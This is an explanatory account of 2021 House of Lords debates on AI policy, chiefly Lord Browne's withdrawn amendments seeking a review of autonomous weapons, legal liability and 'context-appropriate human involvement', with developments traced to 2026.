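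Lord Sharpe of Epsom, for the government, did not dispute the substance of Hamwee's argument. He said ministers were considering automated decisions in a wider consultation on data protection, which had closed three days earlier, and would respond in the spring. Lord Rosser, for Labour, worried that the same consultation included a proposal to remove Article 22, the rule behind section 14, from UK law. The Public Law Project (2021), a legal charity, objected to that proposal two days later. Hamwee told Sharpe that her concern was "far more than navigating terminology" and withdrew the amendment. She could still pursue the issue through the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, which she chaired and which was already taking evidence on new technologies in law enforcement.

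On 29 November Clement-Jones introduced his own bill to make public authorities assess the impact of automated decision-making systems when buying or developing them. It would also have created a minister for standards in algorithm use. Bills from members outside the government rarely become law. When last updated in April 2022, the page for UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithm Bill* (2021) still showed only the version he had introduced.

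### The all-party groups

Members also worked on AI through all-party parliamentary groups. MPs and peers with a shared interest set up these informal groups, and an outside organisation often handles the administration. Unlike select committees, the groups cannot compel witnesses, and the government does not have to respond to their reports.

The group on AI held three evidence sessions to inform the strategy. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who had sat on the Lords AI committee, co-hosted the third on 20 September, two days before the strategy was published and surely too late to change much. Holmes (2021) reported that the five speakers mostly agreed that the barriers to using AI were skills, data and funding. Many suggested a government fund to help smaller companies adopt digital technology. Holmes thought Britain would "fail badly" if it tried to outspend China and the United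 States, and should compete on ethical AI instead.

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work began an inquiry in May into AI and surveillance in the workplace, and in November it proposed an Accountability for Algorithms Act, according to SCL's *All Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work issues report* (2021).

### What became of the commitments

Ministers missed their two most important deadlines. The Defence AI Strategy, due by December 2021, came out in June 2022, and the white paper on regulation, due in early 2022, came out in March 2023. They did better on the AI Standards Hub, which Clement-Jones described as "recently created" in May 2022. The law on automated decisions moved away from what Hamwee had wanted. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, Clement-Jones objected that the bill, which became law in June 2025, removed the general prohibition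 on solely automated decisions. On 17 November 2025 Holmes asked when the government would publish its consultation on AI legislation and introduce a bill, and the minister replied in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) that she could not confirm the timing. The UK still had no general AI law on 22 January 2026, when Lord Leong, for the government, defended regulation through existing regulators, guided by common principles, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This approach combined two of the options ministers had listed in 2021. In the same exchange Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, a Labour peer, asked about the government's promise to consult and legislate on AGI and superintelligence, which she said experts warned could lead to human extinction.

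## Autonomous weapons and the amendments on military AI, March to November

Lord Browne of Ladyton, the former Labour defence secretary, tried three times in 2021 to make the government review how AI would change the legal position of British troops. He proposed much the same clause for two bills, the Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Bill in the spring and the Armed Forces Bill in the autumn. Clement-Jones and Houghton supported him throughout. Lord Craig of Radley, who like Houghton was a former Chief of the Defence Staff, joined them for the second bill.

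### The clause and its three versions

The clause would have required the defence secretary to commission a review, within three months of the act passing, of how growing autonomy in military systems, including weapons, might affect legal proceedings against service personnel. The reviewers would have had to consider what protection and guidance troops needed, how British and international law should change, and what new technology might come from the ministry, its allies and private companies. The defence secretary would then have had a year to report to Parliament. The clause would not have banned or restricted any weapon.

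Peers debated the first version, Amendment 32 to the Overseas Operations Bill, on 11 March. Browne tabled the clause for the Armed Forces Bill on 13 September, according to the House of Lords' *Armed Forces Bill* (2021), and peers debated it as Amendment 59 on 8 November. The wording had hardly changed since March, but for Report stage on 23 November he revised the clause as Amendment 29, whose text is in Hansard's *Armed Forces Bill Debate* (2021). He removed the references to overseas operations, so that the review would cover military operations anywhere. He also added a subject, Britain's part in international efforts to secure a "new legally binding instrument" on the use of such technology in war.

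Browne told peers that night that this was the fourth debate on the clause or a variant of it. The clause itself had come up only twice before, in March and on 8 November, the two occasions Clement-Jones mentioned. Browne was probably also counting the Report stage of the Overseas Operations Bill in April, when he returned to the subject while speaking to another peer's amendment, though he may have meant an oral question on autonomous weapons on 1 November.

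### The drone pilot

Ministers introduced the Overseas Operations Bill to protect troops from repeated legal action over past campaigns such as Iraq and Afghanistan. It created a presumption against prosecuting them, but only for alleged conduct outside the British Isles while they were deployed on overseas operations. On 11 March, Browne asked whether someone who flies a drone from a control room in Britain in support of troops abroad was deployed overseas, and whether their conduct took place outside the British Isles.

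Baroness Goldie, the defence minister, did not answer that day, saying that the effect of new technology on the law of the battlefield was outside the scope of the bill. Hansard's *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Bill Debate* (2021) records that she answered no in a letter of 25 March, which Browne read out at Report stage. Ministers had considered drone pilots when they designed the bill and had decided to leave them out, even though they counted as part of an overseas operation.

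Her reasons were that a pilot in Britain did not personally face attack or the threat of it, and would have less difficulty recording decisions and keeping evidence than someone in the theatre of operations. The exclusion would also apply to others who might take part remotely in future. But the bill's presumption would protect service personnel who used the same technology while deployed in the theatre.

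The point about evidence is good, because part of the case for the bill was that people struggle to reconstruct what happened in combat. The point about danger is weaker. Browne had already cited Wing Commander Damian Killeen, who told the BBC in 2015 that crews operating drones over Iraq and Syria might be at greater risk of mental trauma. Lord Tunnicliffe, for Labour, added that drone operators switched daily between potentially lethal operations and family life. The passage Browne read out dealt only with physical danger, but another part of the bill required courts to consider how proceedings would affect the mental health of service witnesses.

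Browne also thought the government was inconsistent about human rights. The bill set a six-year limit on civil claims arising from overseas operations, including claims by injured soldiers against the ministry. Lord Stewart of Dirleton, a government law officer, had said that exempting service personnel from this limit would probably breach the European Convention on Human Rights, because the ministry's civilians working alongside them would not get the same exemption. Browne asked how ministers could then treat two groups of service personnel differently on the same operation. The convention allows differences in treatment that have an objective justification, and the letter at least gave one, so the two positions don't quite contradict each other. Browne was not persuaded. By November the bill was law, and he told peers that leaving out remote operators breached their human rights and that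 Parliament had to "go back and correct it".

### Who would answer for a mistake

Browne was more worried about weapons that fire without a human decision than about drones, whose pilots decide when to fire. On 8 November, according to Hansard, he asked whom a court would try if such a weapon committed a war crime: the soldier, the commanders, the company that made it, or the person who wrote the code. Unless the law required meaningful human control, he said, there would be "war crimes with no war criminals to hold accountable". He thought this would damage the laws of war in general, because in his experience they depended on armed forces choosing to observe them rather than on enforcement.

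To show that the problem already existed, he cited a United Nations report on fighting in Libya in March 2020. According to the report, drones that could choose their own targets had "hunted down" retreating forces. He acknowledged that it did not explicitly say the drones had killed anyone. He also quoted Stanley McChrystal, the retired American general who had led coalition forces in Afghanistan. McChrystal expected armed forces to hand lethal decisions to AI because a hypersonic missile approaching an aircraft carrier would leave no time for people to track it or for senior officers to decide.

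Houghton had made a related argument in March, saying that personal liability would not disappear when machines took over parts of the fighting but might become "considerably more opaque". He wanted the ministry to settle who could authorise what before it relied on the new systems. He also suspected that the government was using technology as "the latest alchemy by which defence can be made affordable", without checking whether it could use it lawfully. According to Hansard, he feared that Britain would have forces "both exquisite and unusable in equal measure".

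In November he added that Britain's enemies could exploit the lack of agreed rules by using autonomous weapons without admitting it, while British forces hesitated over what was allowed. He therefore wanted Britain to treat the law as a weapon, establishing what its own forces could do and constraining its adversaries. Browne, a former lawyer, said he feared he agreed, but would have to think about it before giving unqualified support.

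Craig gave the example of a remote strike that accidentally kills a civilian, whose child grows up and sues the people who controlled or authorised it. He asked whether the loss of the official records would be any defence, and what would happen if an ally shared control of the aircraft or if the control station was on foreign territory. On 23 November, in Hansard's *All 1 Lord Clement-Jones contributions to the Armed Forces Act 2021* (2021), he said ministers should have the answers before the next operation. He suggested that they also look at combat immunity, a legal doctrine that shields armed forces from some claims over what they do in battle.

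Browne and Craig both wanted clear law, but for somewhat different reasons. Browne wanted to be sure that someone would answer for an unlawful killing, while Craig mainly wanted to spare troops years of litigation for following orders. Clear rules would help with both, up to a point. Browne also said he wanted a 24-year-old using these weapons to know "with confidence" that he or she was acting lawfully. But if the law clears the 24-year-old, either someone else is responsible or nobody is. The clause called for recommendations on "favourable legal environments" for the armed forces, which is closer to Craig's concern than to Browne's.

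The peers also wanted to see the legal checks that the ministry said it was already doing. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to examine whether new weapons are lawful. Browne complained that eight countries, including the United States, published their reviews and Britain did not. Goldie told peers in March and again in November that the ministry rigorously reviewed all new capabilities. On 23 November Browne said he was satisfied that this was happening, but still could not understand why the government kept the reviews secret. A complete review might reveal what a weapon can do, which is a reason to withhold parts of it but a weak reason to withhold all of it.

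### Goldie's case against a review

Goldie gave her fullest reply on 8 November. She said existing law protected troops using new technology no less than those using conventional weapons, because its general principle was to "focus on the action, rather than the tool". She is right about the central rules of war, which forbid a soldier to attack civilians deliberately, whether with a rifle or a swarm of drones. But the principle doesn't fit Article 36, which is a rule about weapons themselves, and it doesn't settle who is liable when an autonomous weapon goes wrong. Criminal guilt usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and someone who launches such a weapon may not know whom it will attack.

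Her own speech contained a better objection. She listed several questions she called vital, including "where in the chain of command does responsibility for AI-related outcomes reside?", and then said the ministry did "not yet have all the answers". If the ministry could not yet say who was responsible, it was in a poor position to assure troops that the law already protected them.

She also argued that a review would be "only a snapshot" of a fast-moving subject and would soon be out of date, and that writing it would take ministry staff away from the practical work of governing military AI.

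Browne conceded the first of these points at once, saying that a report on the subject would probably date quickly whenever it was published. For the same reason he disliked talk of a "race" for the technology, since a race needs a finishing line. He then turned to artificial general intelligence, which he described as hypothetical but likely. He imagined a moment when people think they have reached the line but the machine disagrees, runs on and looks back "at us and laughs". He had spent part of the previous weekend with AI experts, and said that their account of existing AI had frightened him and their account of general intelligence had "terrified" him. He wanted governments to regulate general intelligence before anyone fully developed it.

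He still wanted ministers to have some way of keeping members informed. On 23 November he denied that a review would slow the ministry down, since it would only compile work that the government ought to be doing anyway. By then he no longer cared about the three-month deadline, as long as ministers promised to do the work openly. Goldie's objection is fair when applied to a single report, but it applies equally to the defence AI strategy that the ministry was writing, which would go out of date just as fast and which nobody suggested abandoning. A duty to report every year would have dealt with the problem, but Browne never put one in the clause.

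### The question of 1 November

A week before the November committee debate, Clement-Jones asked Goldie about a treaty on autonomous weapons. Government experts from many countries had been discussing these weapons under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and at their August meeting some had called for a binding agreement with prohibitions and positive duties. According to Hansard, Goldie replied that Britain and its partners were "unconvinced by the calls for a further binding instrument". They thought international humanitarian law already provided a robust framework.

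Clement-Jones said this put the government at odds with nearly 70 countries and thousands of scientists, and asked it to let British representatives negotiate a treaty when the convention's members met on 2 December. Goldie answered that states had failed to agree on a definition of these weapons. She thought it more useful to work out which characteristics would allow a system to comply with the law, and to base norms on those.

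This argument has some merit, because a ban is hard to apply if the states bound by it disagree about what it covers. But states often settle definitions by negotiating, and Britain was declining to negotiate. Baroness Bennett pointed out on 23 November that states had eventually agreed their bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside this convention. In the same debate, Clement-Jones said of Goldie's answer that if the government thought it so important to understand the characteristics of these systems, that was "a direct invitation to pass this amendment".

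Most of the other peers who spoke on 1 November wanted a simpler assurance. Lord West described drones the size of his hand that could recognise a person's face and kill them with a small explosive charge. He asked whether a human would always make the decision to kill. Goldie said all weapons had to comply with humanitarian law. Lord Lancaster of Kimbolton, a Conservative, asked where exactly in the process a human would intervene, and she said that British forces "do not use systems that employ lethal force without context-appropriate human involvement".

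Another Labour peer asked Goldie to say unequivocally that there would always be human oversight. She replied that it was impossible to transfer accountability to a machine. That did not guarantee oversight, because a commander can be accountable for a weapon that nobody is overseeing. When Baroness Smith asked again whether every decision to take a life would involve a person, Goldie repeated the sentence she had given Lancaster.

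### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

Smith asked on 8 November what the phrase meant. Goldie said it meant that a person exercised "some form of control" over the weapon's effect in a way that satisfied international humanitarian law. That person might direct the weapon while it was operating, or only limit it in advance by "setting clear operational parameters".

Goldie's definition allows both real-time control and preset parameters, provided the attack is lawful, but the two are very different. If a commander sent an armed drone to destroy enemy radars, an operator with real-time control might watch through its camera and approve each strike, or at least be able to call one off. With preset parameters, the commander might choose an area, a period of time and a type of radar before launch. The drone would then find and attack anything that matched, without anyone needing to watch.

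A drone working within preset parameters would count as autonomous under the US definition that British ministers had published in February, because it needs no further human action once activated. Britain could therefore oppose weapons without context-appropriate human involvement and still use weapons that the United States would call autonomous.

The commander's actual control depends on the parameters. Ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea leaves far less room for a terrible mistake than a day over a city. Goldie required only that the parameters be clear. A photograph of a face is arguably a clear parameter, so even West's miniature drone might pass that part of the test. The drone might still be illegal under humanitarian law, for instance if it could not detect that its target had surrendered, but that law applies anyway. On this definition, a person has enough control when the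 weapon's use complies with existing law, so the government's phrase adds nothing to that law.

McChrystal's missile example is the best argument for such a loose phrase. If a person had to approve every shot, a ship might be unable to defend itself against a fast enough attack, so some weapons need to fire within limits that people set beforehand. That argument supports letting weapons shoot down missiles, but not letting them choose which people to kill, and ministers could have set a stricter rule for that.

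Browne said Goldie had answered Smith "very cleverly but very accurately". He said British forces already deployed weapons that many people would consider autonomous because they acted so independently. Those people would not accept that designing the limits within which a weapon operates amounts to meaningful human control, he said, though he added that he was not saying he agreed with them. Bennett, in Hansard's *Armed Forces Bill Debate*, thought the government had retreated from what it told the charity UNA-UK in February, that British weapons "will always be under human control".

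### Withdrawal and after

Browne withdrew all three amendments, so the Lords never voted on a review and ministers had no legal duty to hold one. He did get meetings, letters and briefings from senior officials, and he repeatedly praised Goldie for them, but they did not entirely reassure him. In his last speech, late on 23 November, he recalled taking an American report to defence ministers in 2013. The report described tests that had broken into American weapons systems using software downloaded from the internet, and said that allies' systems were vulnerable too. He said he had yet to meet a defence minister of that generation who had read it. He had also just heard General Sir Richard Barrons, a former head of Joint Forces Command, say on a podcast that autonomous weapons already existed and were unstoppable. Browne doubted that ministers understood the technology well enough to control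 people who thought that way.

Ministers had meanwhile kept pointing to the Defence AI Strategy, which they had been promising for May 2021. On 1 November Goldie said that when officials told her it would appear in the autumn, she had pointed out that the autumn "had pretty well come and gone". She promised it "in early course", and a week later "in the coming months". The ministry published it in June 2022, along with a policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, that kept both halves of Goldie's definition of human involvement.

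In 2023 the Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems, which carried out the full inquiry into military AI that Clement-Jones's own committee had called for in 2018. The House of Lords' *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) lists him, Browne and Houghton as members. According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, the committee wanted ministers to put "ambitious, safe and responsible" into practice and to give Parliament a larger role in decisions about autonomous weapons. Browne had been asking for something close to this in November 2021.

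Naval Technology reported that the committee also proposed defining a "fully" autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. A weapon working within preset parameters could easily meet that definition, so it would have covered some of the weapons that Goldie's phrase allowed. Ministers did not adopt a definition. When peers debated the report in 2024, Holmes asked ministers to reopen the question, saying that it was hard to plan for such weapons at all without a definition (*Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*).

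Another Armed Forces Bill was in committee in the Commons in April 2026, according to Hansard's *Armed Forces Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026), and reached the Lords by June. Members had another chance to propose a review like Browne's, but it is not clear whether anyone did.
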